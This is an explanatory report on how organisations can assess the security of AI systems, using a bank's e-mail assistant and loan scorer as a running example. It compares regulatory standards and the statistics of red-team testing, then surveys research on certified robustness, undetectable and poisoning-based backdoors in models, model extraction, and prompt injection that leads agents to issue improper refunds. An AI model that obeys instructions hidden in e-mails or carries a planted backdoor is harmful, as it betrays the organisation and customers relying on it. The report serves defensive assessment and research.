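| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Resilience to attack, including poisoning and evasion | Technical documentation, signed test reports | Neither |
| CEN-CENELEC prEN 18282 | No; may bring a presumption of conformity | Measures against each class of attack | Records of threats, risks, measures and tests | Types of test; numerical thresholds unlikely |
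| EU Code of Practice, security part | Voluntary, but supports a legal duty | A security goal and protection of model weights | Reports to the Commission, security reviews | Some types of test; no numerical threshold |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | No, unless a contract requires it | 13 principles from design to disposal | Not yet settled; TS 104 216 unfinished | Neither |
| UK Code of Practice | No | The same 13 principles | The organisation's own records | Neither |
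| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | No | Evaluate and document security and resilience | The organisation's own evaluation | Neither |
| NIST overlays and profile | No | Security controls and outcomes adapted to AI | Documents, interviews, tests of controls | Procedures for assessing general controls; no attack threshold |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | No | A management process for AI risks | An accredited auditor's certificate | Neither for attacks |
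| ISO/IEC 27090 | No | Guidance on threats to AI systems | None; guidance only | No threshold |
| Singapore's guidelines and addendum | No | Security across the life cycle; agents | The organisation's own records | Suggested tests and tools; no threshold |
| Cyber Trust mark | No | Organisation-wide cyber security | An independent assessor's certificate | Criteria for the organisation, not for attacks on its model |

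### One provision, applied to the bank

The ninth principle of ETSI EN 304 223, on testing, shows how much an assessor can verify using such a text. Suppose an assessor visits the bank to check its assistant against the standard.

The April specification requires developers to ensure that any system they release has been tested as part of a security assessment process. The assessor asks for the test report and the threat model. ETSI's *TR 104 128* (2025), a guide to the specification, suggests basing the tests on the threats identified in the threat model. In one of its examples, the threat model for a chatbot that accepts PDF files identifies prompt injection through the PDFs, so the testers focus on that. The equivalent for the bank is e-mail. If the threat model lists malicious e-mails but the test report describes only messages typed into the chat window, the assessor has found a serious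 gap without having to test the system. If the threat model leaves out e-mails, the assessor can object to that too, since threat analysis is itself a requirement.

System Operators shall also test a system before they deploy it, with support from its Developers. The assessor compares the version of the language model in the test report with the version now in service, because the results may no longer hold if the host has replaced the model. ETSI recommends, but does not require, that Developers treat a major update as a new version and repeat the security tests.

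Using independent testers is also only a recommendation. ETSI suggests hiring accredited external penetration testers for a chatbot and adding AI-specific attacks to the annual penetration test. If the bank used its own staff, the assessor can note this as a weakness but cannot call it a breach of the standard. Similarly, the host "should" share its test results but is not required to. If it refuses, the bank may have no evidence about the assistant's central component. The bank must still carry out due diligence on the host, and the guide suggests asking for evidence of compliance with the specification, which will usually be another document.

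For the loan scorer, the assessor looks for tests of evasion. The guide mentions the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, the attack library that IMDA built into AI Verify's toolkit, so the bank may already have the software. Developers should also check that a model's outputs don't let users reconstruct it. In the guide's example of a fraud detection model, the developer replaces exact scores with broad risk levels. Hiding the score slows extraction but doesn't prevent it. The assessor can quickly check whether the bank hides its scores by opening its eligibility page and seeing whether one appears.

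If the bank relies on staff to approve certain refunds, the assessor should ask how well they do it. When organisations use human oversight to control a risk, ETSI requires them to verify it. In its guide to the code, the UK government recommends measuring whether reviewers reach correct decisions, for example whether they can tell real fraud from false alarms. The bank could add some fraudulent refund requests to the queue and count how many the staff approve.

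Suppose the bank has done all this. Independent testers sent the assistant 500 e-mails with hidden instructions, and 12 of them produced an improper refund, an attack success rate of 2.4%. EN 304 223 sets no pass mark for this rate. It requires operators to apply controls in line with their "corporate risk tolerance", so the bank must decide whether the rate is acceptable. If refunds are capped at £50, an attacker who sent 10,000 similar e-mails could expect about 240 refunds, worth at most £12,000. The bank might accept that risk, particularly if it would notice the attack early, but without the cap the losses could be ruinous.

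A single threshold for every AI system would therefore make little sense. But ETSI could require an organisation to set its own threshold before testing begins, and to explain it in terms of the possible loss. An assessor could check that easily, and the bank could no longer wait to see the result before deciding what was acceptable.

### Whether certification predicts fewer breaches

EN 304 223 dates from December 2025 and prEN 18282 is still a draft, so nobody has had time to find out whether organisations that pass these checks suffer fewer attacks on their AI systems. Ordinary cyber security has older schemes. One of the best known is the UK's Cyber Essentials, launched in 2014, which covers five basic controls: firewalls, secure configuration, software updates, user access control and malware protection. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Urges Organizations to Get Cyber Essentials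 Certified* (2024) explains that the basic level is a verified self-assessment. A higher level adds hands-on technical checks.

Organisations with a Cyber Essentials certificate are 92% less likely to claim on their insurance than those without one, according to a speech published as the UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*. NCSC notes that the data came from the provider of the free cyber insurance that accompanies certification. The agency's 2023 annual review gave an earlier figure of 80%. CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024), a vendor's summary, says the 80% figure compares certified organisations with others that had the same insurance policy but no certificate. This is a better comparison than one between certified firms and the whole economy.

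Insurance claims are not the same as breaches, however. Let *b* be the share of organisations that suffer a breach in a year, and *k* the share of those that then make a claim. The insurer observes only the product *bk*, and the 92% figure means that

(*b*₁*k*₁) / (*b*₀*k*₀) = 0.08

where 1 stands for certified organisations and 0 for the others. A small firm that received its policy free with a certificate may forget that it has one. If certified firms were only half as likely to claim after a breach, the ratio of breach rates would be 0.16, and the true reduction would be 84%. Forgetfulness on that scale would hardly dent the result.

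Selection is a bigger problem, because careful organisations may be more likely to seek a certificate. Suppose that careful firms make 1 claim per 1,000 each year and careless firms make 20, and that a certificate has no effect on either. If 95% of certified firms are careful, but only 10% of the others are, certified firms will average about 2 claims per 1,000 and the others about 18. Certification would then appear to cut claims by 89% even though it prevented none. These assumptions are extreme, and the five controls do block real attacks, so selection probably explains only part of the gap, but we cannot tell from the insurance figures alone how much.

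The UK government's 2023 evaluation of the scheme doesn't settle this either. It drew on 606 survey responses from current and former users, in-depth interviews with 33 of them, three case studies and a comparison survey. Many of the results are opinions, and people who have paid for a certificate have some reason to think well of it. For example, CyberSmart reports that 80% of respondents agreed that certification can reduce the cost of a common, unsophisticated attack, and that 69% had noticed an increase in competitiveness. The government also claims in a speech that organisations which require their suppliers to be certified experience fewer incidents through third parties, but it gives no figure.

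A more informative study would follow similar organisations before and after certification, or offer free certification to a random half of a group of applicants. It could also compare the scheme's two levels, firms that passed the hands-on checks and similar firms that only completed the self-assessment. If the first group had fewer breaches, this would be direct evidence of what technical tests add beyond documents.

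The favourable results apply only partly to AI systems. NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure* describes the scheme's threat model as an attack from the internet using publicly known tools. The controls work against such attacks for reasons that engineers understand well. For example, once a company has installed an update, an attack that depends on the old flaw stops working. The bank's servers face the same attacks, so a Cyber Essentials certificate is some evidence that a stranger won't break in through an unpatched web server and steal the loan scorer.

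A Cyber Essentials certificate is hardly any evidence that an organisation can stop the fraud ring that repays small loans for a year to plant a backdoor, or the customer who hides instructions in an e-mail. Neither attack needs a firewall to fail or a password to leak. An update can remove a known software flaw, but no update reliably removes prompt injection. Many of the checks for AI systems are also vaguer than the five Cyber Essentials controls. "Conduct a threat analysis" leaves far more room for a poor answer than "install security updates within 14 days", which is roughly the Cyber Essentials requirement for serious flaws.

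Collecting the missing evidence for AI would require a large study. If 1% of uncertified organisations suffered a successful attack on an AI system each year, and certification halved that rate, researchers would need to follow about 4,700 certified and 4,700 uncertified organisations for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The organisations would also have to notice and report the attacks. A bank that never tests whether its assistant obeys malicious e-mails may record the refunds it issues in response to them as ordinary customer service.

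## What mathematics can guarantee about security, and where testing runs out

Sample size also limits what the bank can learn from testing a single system. Suppose it repairs the assistant after the 12 improper refunds, and the testers then send 300 new e-mails with hidden instructions and don't get a single refund. By the same calculation as for the employees' 40 typed prompts, the bank can be 95% confident that the true success rate per e-mail is below 1%, if the trials are independent. For *n* clean trials, the upper bound is

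1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. Medical researchers use it when a trial records no cases of a side effect, and the guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells them to ask how thorough the detection methods were. The bank's testers could likewise miss successful attacks if they read only the assistant's replies and never check whether money left the account.

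Many published test sets are too small to catch rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives exact upper bounds on a model's failure rate when a test finds no failures. The bound is 0.57% after 520 prompts and 0.14% after 2,100, the size of the largest set the paper reviewed. A model that produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts would pass all 313 prompts in StrongREJECT, a public test set, 73% of the time.

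The trials must also be independent. If the bank's testers wrote ten templates and sent 30 copies of each, and each template either always works or never does, they have run only ten independent trials, and the bound is 26%. Published zeros are often hard to interpret for this reason. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results from AI developers and found that one counted repeated runs of a single task, while another counted tasks, each attempted 30 times. A "0%" reported without a denominator may include some successes, since 2 in 500 rounds to 0%.

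### Repeated attempts

Even a very low attack success rate may not protect the bank for long. At 0.1% per attempt, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of at least one success. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.1%, the bank would need about 3,000 trials with no successful attack. It would need about 58,000 to show with the same confidence that an attacker who sends 1,000 e-mails has less than a 5% chance of getting even one refund.

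The formula for independent attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, overestimates how often real attacks succeed when repeated. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that one strong prompt injection got through to Anthropic's model 4.7% of the time in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results for two later models. VentureBeat reports figures for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without extra safeguards. The last column shows the success rate for repeated attempts, calculated from the single-attempt rate as if every attempt were independent and equally likely to work.

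| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts, measured | Same number, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

The likely reason is that some targets are more vulnerable than others. If an attack always succeeds in 5 scenarios out of 100 and never in the other 95, the success rate is 5% on the first attempt and still 5% on the hundredth. If a bank's assistant is one of the five, the attack succeeds against it every time, despite the low overall rate.

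In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues use such differences to predict failures that a small test would miss. For each prompt, they estimate the probability that the model gives a harmful answer, which can be above zero even if every observed answer was harmless. They take the ten highest probabilities, convert them to a scale on which extreme values tend to follow a straight line, and extend the line to larger numbers of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. But they assume that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts and that attackers don't adapt.

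### Attackers who choose their inputs

An adaptive attacker breaks even the 3/*n* bound, because the bound applies to an average. Let *p*(*x*) be the chance that e-mail *x* gets an improper refund, and *q*(*x*) the chance that the testers pick that e-mail. Clean trials put a limit on

Σ *q*(*x*) *p*(*x*)

but the attacker is looking for the largest *p*(*x*), which can be 100% when the average is tiny. Suppose that exactly one of a million possible wordings gets a refund, and that it works every time. Testers who pick 300 at random will almost certainly miss it, and they would need about three million picks for a 95% chance of finding it. An attacker may find it much sooner by changing the wording after each refusal, or by practising on a similar model at home.

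Results also don't carry over from one way of using a model to another. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. If those attempts were independent, this would give an upper bound of 1.5% on the attack success rate. In the graphical interface, the same model failed on more than one attempt in six. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Opus 5 had no failures in 129 browser scenarios. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 2.3%, but only for scenarios drawn the same way as those 129.

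Testers can and should adapt their attacks too. Anthropic tested an adaptive attacker that combined several known techniques and obtained a success rate of 1%, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes as meaningful risk. An adaptive test gives better evidence than a fixed list of attacks, but no formula converts its success rate into a bound on what a more skilful attacker would achieve. Success rates are also hard to compare. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that anyone can raise an attack's success rate by trying each prompt several times and counting one success as enough.

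### Certified robustness

To deal with an attacker who can choose any input, the bank would need a guarantee that covers every input within some limit. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, provide one for classifiers. Their method replaces a classifier's answer with the answer it gives most often when someone adds random noise to the input. For the loan scorer, it would work like this:

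1. The bank chooses a noise level *σ* and trains an ordinary classifier on applications with that much noise added to the numbers.
2. When an application arrives, the bank runs 100 noisy copies of it through the classifier and notes the most common answer, A.
3. It runs another 100,000 noisy copies and counts how many give A. From the count it calculates a lower bound on *p*_A, the probability of A under noise, at 99.9% confidence.
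4. If the bound is one half or less, the bank abstains and passes the application to a human. Otherwise it returns A together with a radius *R*.

No change to the application smaller than *R* can alter the smoothed answer. The radius is

*R* = (*σ*/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B))

where *p*_B is an upper bound on the probability of the next most common answer, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For example, if *σ* = 0.5, *p*_A = 0.9 and *p*_B = 0.1, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 1.28 and −1.28, and *R* is about 0.64.

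The proof considers the worst possible classifier. Changing the application by *δ* moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. Since the old and new clouds largely overlap, a small move can't change the most common answer. Among all classifiers that return A for a share *p*_A of the old cloud, the one that loses A fastest has a straight boundary at right angles to the move. Even for that classifier, the probability of A after the move is

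Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − ‖*δ*‖/*σ*)

With two possible answers, A remains the more common as long as this value is above one half, that is, when ‖*δ*‖ is less than *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*_A). The argument holds for any classifier, whatever its size or structure.

However, the guarantee is limited and slow to compute. Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. At a radius of 0.5, they could certify a correct answer for 49% of the images, while the smoothed classifier's ordinary accuracy was 67%. At a radius of 3, they could certify only 12%. These radii cover only small changes. A radius of 1, for example, is enough to change 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. Certifying one image took 110 seconds.

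The certificate also doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct, only that it stays the same. It measures change as straight-line distance, which suits pixels but not loan applications. The bank would have to decide how many pounds of income equal one change of employer, and an applicant who invents an employer may be well outside the radius. An attacker can also make the bank abstain often by making changes that fall just inside the radius. For the assistant, this kind of certificate would be almost useless, because even one hidden sentence in an e-mail is a large change by most measures, and an attacker can add more.

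In 2026, researchers were still trying to reduce the computation the method requires and extend it to other kinds of data. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes substitute certificates that require less computation, though some of its theory still relies on smoothing. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies smoothing to network traffic. In its experiments, the classifier withstood attacks more often than the certificates guaranteed, by up to 30 percentage points on one dataset. A certificate can therefore make a system look weaker than it is against today's attacks. The two figures are not quite comparable, however, because the certified figure also counts ordinary mistakes and abstentions as failures.

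For agents such as the assistant, a more promising guarantee comes from the software around the model. According to PYMNTS, Microsoft's FIDES uses information flow control to prevent indirect prompt injection deterministically. Ordinary code labels each piece of data by its source and blocks actions that depend on untrusted data. The bank's refund tool could reject any request that the assistant made after reading an outside e-mail. If the labels were correct, no wording could get past this rule, but honest customers who asked for refunds by e-mail would have to wait for a human.

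### Differential privacy

The first proof that smoothing works borrowed from differential privacy, as Cohen and colleagues note. Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the result of a computation, and when the computation is training a model, it limits membership inference. A training procedure *M* satisfies it if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record, and any set *S* of possible models,

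Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + *δ*

Here *ε* measures privacy loss, and *δ* is a very small allowance for failure (unrelated to the *δ* used above for a change to an input).

Now let *S* be all the models that would lead an attacker to guess that a certain customer's record was in the training data. If the record was there, the probability on the left is the attacker's true-positive rate. If it was not, the probability on the right is the false-positive rate. Therefore

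true-positive rate ≤ e^*ε* × false-positive rate + *δ*

Suppose the attacker wrongly flags 1% of the people who were not in the data, and *δ* is close to zero. With *ε* = 1, the attacker can correctly identify at most 2.7% of those who were. With *ε* = 8, the formula gives 2,981%, which sets no limit, and a second inequality, for the attacker's "no" guesses, lowers the maximum only to 99.97%. A large *ε* does offer some protection against very cautious attackers. If the attacker wrongly flags only one in 10,000 people who were not in the data, then with *ε* = 8 they can correctly identify at most about 30% of those who were.

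This is a much stronger kind of statement than a test result because it covers every attacker, including one who has the model's weights, unlimited computing power and a method that nobody has invented yet. Developers usually obtain it by limiting how much each record can influence each step of training and then adding random noise. This tends to make the model less accurate, so they are tempted to choose a large *ε*. With a large *ε*, the proof no longer rules out successful attacks, though they might still fail, so experiments have to show what attackers can do in practice.

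An assessor should ask what counts as one record. If a customer has taken out five loans and the bank set *ε* = 1 for each loan, the guarantee for that customer weakens to *ε* = 5, and at a 1% false-positive rate the cap disappears. The assessor also has to examine the training code and its settings, because *ε* can't be worked out from the finished model. The guarantee doesn't protect the original records, which a thief can copy from the bank's database.

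### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Smoothing and differential privacy both help an honest developer, but some developers may be dishonest. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train its loan classifier. The company secretly sells a service that tells applicants which digits of their application to change so that the bank approves the loan. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the bank may not find this backdoor, however much it tests the classifier before paying for it.

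Their first method uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a signature checker to the classifier. If some of the less important digits of an application form a valid signature of the rest, the checker approves the loan. Otherwise the original classifier decides.

The proof is by contradiction. The modified classifier differs from the original only on applications that contain a valid signature. Testers without the key who found such an application would have forged a signature, so if nobody can forge signatures in a reasonable time, nobody can find the difference by testing. The method works for any classifier and requires only that secure signatures exist, which is a standard assumption in most of modern cryptography. Signatures take up hundreds of bits, so a scanned payslip has plenty of room for one, but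 a short loan form probably has too little.

An expert who examined the classifier's weights might notice the signature checker. The second method withstands such an examination, but it works only for certain simple networks, whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The company draws these numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern. Anyone who knows the pattern can add it to an application and reverse the decision. Any test that could distinguish these numbers from ordinary random ones would also solve a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe is too hard even for quantum computers. The company can use exactly the training data and algorithm that the bank asked for, because it tampers only with the random numbers.

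The result depends on three assumptions: the cryptographic problems are hard, the testers have limited computing power, and the attacker controls the training or at least its source of randomness. It shows only that some backdoors are undetectable, so an ordinary scanner may still find one left by a careless attacker.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) raises a serious objection to the lattice-based version. Many classifiers can already be fooled by small changes to their inputs, and someone without the secret pattern can efficiently find changes that work better than the backdoor, so the backdoor would give its owner no real advantage. The paper constructs a different kind of backdoor, in networks with many layers, that makes very different inputs produce almost the same output. Even unlimited computing power would barely help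 a tester tell the altered networks from unaltered ones, and people without the key can't efficiently find inputs that collide in this way. But the construction requires a fixed random first layer and limits on how sharply the later layers can respond.

Commercial models are not usually built that way. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) claims to extend the 2022 guarantee to modern image classifiers. In one experiment, a trigger made the altered model mistake ships for trucks 93% of the time, compared with 33% for a clean model. Overall accuracy fell from 94% to 91%, but a buyer who never saw the clean model would have no baseline for noticing the drop.

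An attacker who can only poison data has less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors planted through the labels of training examples, as when an insider at the bank relabels defaulted loans. If the training procedure can learn the trigger from those labels, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it by running the same procedure, so a trigger that is too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard to plant. However, the defender needs examples of the trigger, which a bank that doesn't suspect an attack won't have.

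### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The bank may be able to neutralise a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. Goldwasser and colleagues considered three ways in 2022:

- The company could prove mathematically that it ran the agreed training procedure, using random numbers that the bank supplied. This works if the bank is only renting computing power, but not if it is paying for the company's expertise. The proof also takes much more computation than the training itself.
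- The bank could train the model a little further, in the hope of disrupting the backdoor. But the company can rebuild any network so that the standard training method leaves its weights exactly as they were.
- The bank could use smoothing, whose guarantee holds even for a malicious classifier. A trigger that changes the application by less than *R* can't alter the smoothed decision. But a company that knows the noise level can design a larger trigger.

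Smoothing also fails if the company corrupts the classifier's answers for every application close to a chosen one, because the smoothed decision is then stable but wrong. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, avoid this by adapting an old technique for correcting faulty programs, so that they never ask the model about the suspicious input or its neighbours. For example, a program might add numbers on a clock face but get a random 15% of sums wrong. To find *x* + *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, asks for *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then asks the program to add the two results. All three answers are right at least 55% of the time, so the user can repeat this with new random numbers and take the most common result.

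If creditworthiness depends roughly linearly on income and debts, the bank can do something similar. It calculates the score for a suspicious application from the model's scores for random, ordinary-looking ones, so the trigger never reaches the model. The proofs cover relationships that are close to linear, polynomial or, for yes-or-no inputs, as simple as a shallow decision tree, but a bank with data that simple might not need to buy a model.

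Such methods have limits. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) proves that no efficient defence against backdoors exists for models complex enough to hide the workings of a program inside them, even when the attacker's trigger has to work for a randomly chosen input.

The bank's best protection for the loan scorer is that it trains the model itself, so it can control the code and the random numbers. For the assistant, the bank has to rely on the host. Here an assessor can learn more from a process check than from a technical test. A reliable record of who trained the model and who could interfere is better evidence than a clean scan, which rules out only the backdoors that the scanner can find.

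### Which claims the bank can support

An assessor can sort the bank's security claims by the kind of support that is possible for them.

| Claim | Status | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| The refund tool never pays more than £50 per request | Provable | The code that enforces the cap is correct, and nobody can bypass it |
| No change smaller than *R* alters this loan decision | Provable, with 99.9% confidence | The bank uses the smoothed classifier, and the distance reflects what applicants can change |
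| An attacker with a 1% false-positive rate can identify at most 2.7% of the people in the training data | Provable | *ε* = 1 with *δ* near zero, correct training code, one record per person |
| Fewer than 1% of malicious e-mails get a refund | Measurable | Independent trials, attackers who write e-mails like the testers', and no change to the model |
| Skilled testers who know the defences rarely succeed within two weeks | Measurable | Applies to attackers with similar skill, access and time |
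| The assistant is secure against prompt injection | Neither | The claim sets no limit on the attacker |
| The hosted model contains no backdoor | Neither | The bank controls neither the training nor the weights |

When the bank can't support a claim about security, it can sometimes support a narrower one. It can't show that the assistant will ignore every malicious e-mail, but it can have ordinary code stop all refunds once the day's total reaches £2,000. An engineer can check that code line by line, and the limit holds however good the attacker's wording is. The bank would still need to decide what to tell honest customers whose refunds the limit blocks.

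## What controlled attack experiments have found

Where no proof is available, researchers attack a system under known conditions and count how often they succeed. They have done this for each kind of attack on the bank's models. Success rates vary greatly, but other people have repeatedly broken defences that had passed their builders' tests.

### Evasion

Much of the evidence on evasion concerns image classifiers and attackers who have the model's weights. Such an attacker can calculate the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error, and then change the image step by step so that the error grows:

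*x*ᵢ₊₁ = Proj(*x*ᵢ + *α* · normalise(∇*L*(*x*ᵢ, *y*)))

Here *L* is the error on image *x* with true label *y*, *α* is the step size, and Proj pulls the image back whenever the total change exceeds the researchers' limit.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, tested nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had accepted that year. All nine supposedly withstood attackers who knew both the weights and the defence. Seven of them relied on making the gradient useless to the attacker. For example, if a defence rounds off the pixel values before classifying the image, a tiny change usually has no effect, so the gradient doesn't show the attacker which way to change the image. But images that fool the classifier still exist, and an attacker can find them by estimating the gradient as though the rounding were not there.

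With this and similar adjustments, Athalye and colleagues completely defeated six of the seven defences and partly defeated the other. They tested four of the seven on a standard collection of small colour photographs, where their ordinary classifier scored 95%. Attacks that changed no pixel by more than 8 steps on a scale of 256 cut accuracy with these defences to between 0% and 9%. The two defences that didn't spoil the gradient both used adversarial training, and the better one still classified 47% of the photographs correctly under attack.

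The same paper lists symptoms of a faulty test. An attack that is allowed to change an image without limit should always succeed, since it could replace the image with a different picture. If it fails, something is wrong with the attack. Random guessing also shouldn't find weaknesses that the gradient attack missed. The bank can use the first check on its loan scorer. If its testers are allowed to rewrite every field of an application and still can't get it approved, their attack tool is probably broken.

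By 2020, inventors of nearly every new defence had run an adaptive test, which uses attacks tailored to the defence, compared with a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen of these defences and bypassed them all using existing techniques. In most cases, the defended classifier became no more accurate under attack than an undefended one. The inventors had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. No single attack would have worked against all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive testing can't be automated.

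AI Verify's toolkit includes a library of standard attacks. The bank has found a real weakness if one of them succeeds against the loan scorer, but it learns much less if they all fail, because nobody has studied the scorer's particular defence and looked for a way round it.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) states that simple variants of known attacks still regularly break defences published at top conferences. It allows one exception, adversarial training in which the developer searches for the worst changes throughout training, but even this protects only against the kinds of change the developer searched for.

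The fraud ring would find evasion harder than these researchers did, because it has neither the loan scorer's weights nor its source code. Accuracy figures for photographs are also weak evidence about loan applications, where an attacker can change only a few fields, but by large amounts.

### Poisoning

Researchers used to measure poisoning as a share of the training data, which made large models look safe. If an attacker needed to control 0.1% of the text, poisoning a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens (fragments of words), would take about 155,000 documents of typical length.

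Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 poisoned training documents were enough to make a language model write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared and behave normally otherwise. The team, which came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each model's training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and then gibberish.

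The team measured the backdoor's effect by comparing how improbable the model's output was with and without the trigger. An increase of 50 on their scale meant visibly damaged text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size, whereas 100 documents had failed to plant the backdoor. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't protect them. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training data.

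The result also held for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a model whose weights anyone can download, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether there were 1,000 clean examples or 100,000. They got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. If the bank fine-tuned a model on old customer e-mails, it could not protect itself simply by adding more e-mails.

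However, Souly and colleagues put the poisoned documents straight into the training data, while a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's selection and filtering. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour, and a more complex backdoor, such as one that makes an agent issue refunds, might take more examples. They didn't test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the safety training that commercial developers add later. In a separate experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

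Assessors should not treat small percentages as reassurance. If a bank reports that outsiders supplied "less than 0.01%" of its training data, that could still be hundreds of records from a single source.

### Model extraction and membership inference

To choose the next token, a language model multiplies an internal list of *h* numbers, *z*, by a large table of weights, *W*. This gives a score for every token in its vocabulary:

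scores = *W* *z*

The scores may number 100,000, but they can vary in only *h* independent ways, however many prompts an attacker sends. An attacker who collects enough sets of scores can work out *h*, and then *W*, apart from an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this kind of attack on commercial models through their ordinary public interfaces. For less than $20, they extracted the entire last layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage. They also found the exact value of *h* for GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that extracting its last layer would cost less than $2,000 in queries.

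An attacker who steals one layer still lacks a working copy, because all the earlier layers remain secret. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) notes that researchers had also stolen other isolated parts of large language models, including the prompts used to adapt them and the procedure for picking each word. The paper itself examines when an attacker could efficiently copy an entire model, but it deals with hidden Markov models and their relatives, which are far simpler than the model behind the bank's assistant.

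The bank's loan scorer is a more realistic target for complete extraction because it is small and has only a few kinds of output. Testers could extract a copy with 10,000 queries and measure how often it agrees with the original on applications new to both. They would also need a baseline, because if the bank approves 80% of applicants, a useless copy that approves everyone will agree with the original 80% of the time.

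*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) tested LiRA, one of the strongest known membership inference attacks, on models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. LiRA requires the attacker to train many reference models for comparison. Earlier researchers had mostly avoided that much computation by using weaker attacks, whose success was often close to chance, or by attacking small models.

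LiRA had only limited success against these language models, with an AUC below 0.7 in practical settings. The AUC is the probability that the attack gives a higher score to a random record from the training data than to a random record from outside it, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The attack requires training a set of language models, which few criminals would do for such a weak result.

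Unfortunately, the AUC is an average and can hide serious leaks. Suppose an attack identifies 5% of the bank's customers with certainty and can only guess about the rest. Its AUC is

0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525

which looks harmless, although one customer in twenty has lost their privacy. The bank should therefore report how many customers an attacker can identify while wrongly flagging, say, one outsider in 1,000. It should also run its own test, because Hayes and colleagues studied models that had read billions of tokens of web text. A small model that goes over the same few thousand customer records many times may remember them better.

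### Prompt injection in public competitions

In spring 2025, almost 2,000 people spent a month trying to make AI agents break their rules, competing for $171,800 in prizes. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. The competition covered 22 models in 44 simulated jobs, such as a medical clerk who must not reveal one patient's records to another. Participants could see how the agent responded and revise their attacks. Automated judges assessed each attempt, and experts from the British and American AI safety institutes decided appeals.

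Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded. They broke every model on every type of forbidden behaviour. Direct attacks through the chat window succeeded in 5.7% of sessions on average, while indirect attacks, hidden in material that the agent read, succeeded in 27.1%. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, where direct attacks succeeded in 4.2% of sessions and indirect attacks in 36.8%. An improper refund is a forbidden action, so the bank's greatest risk is from attacks hidden in incoming e-mail.

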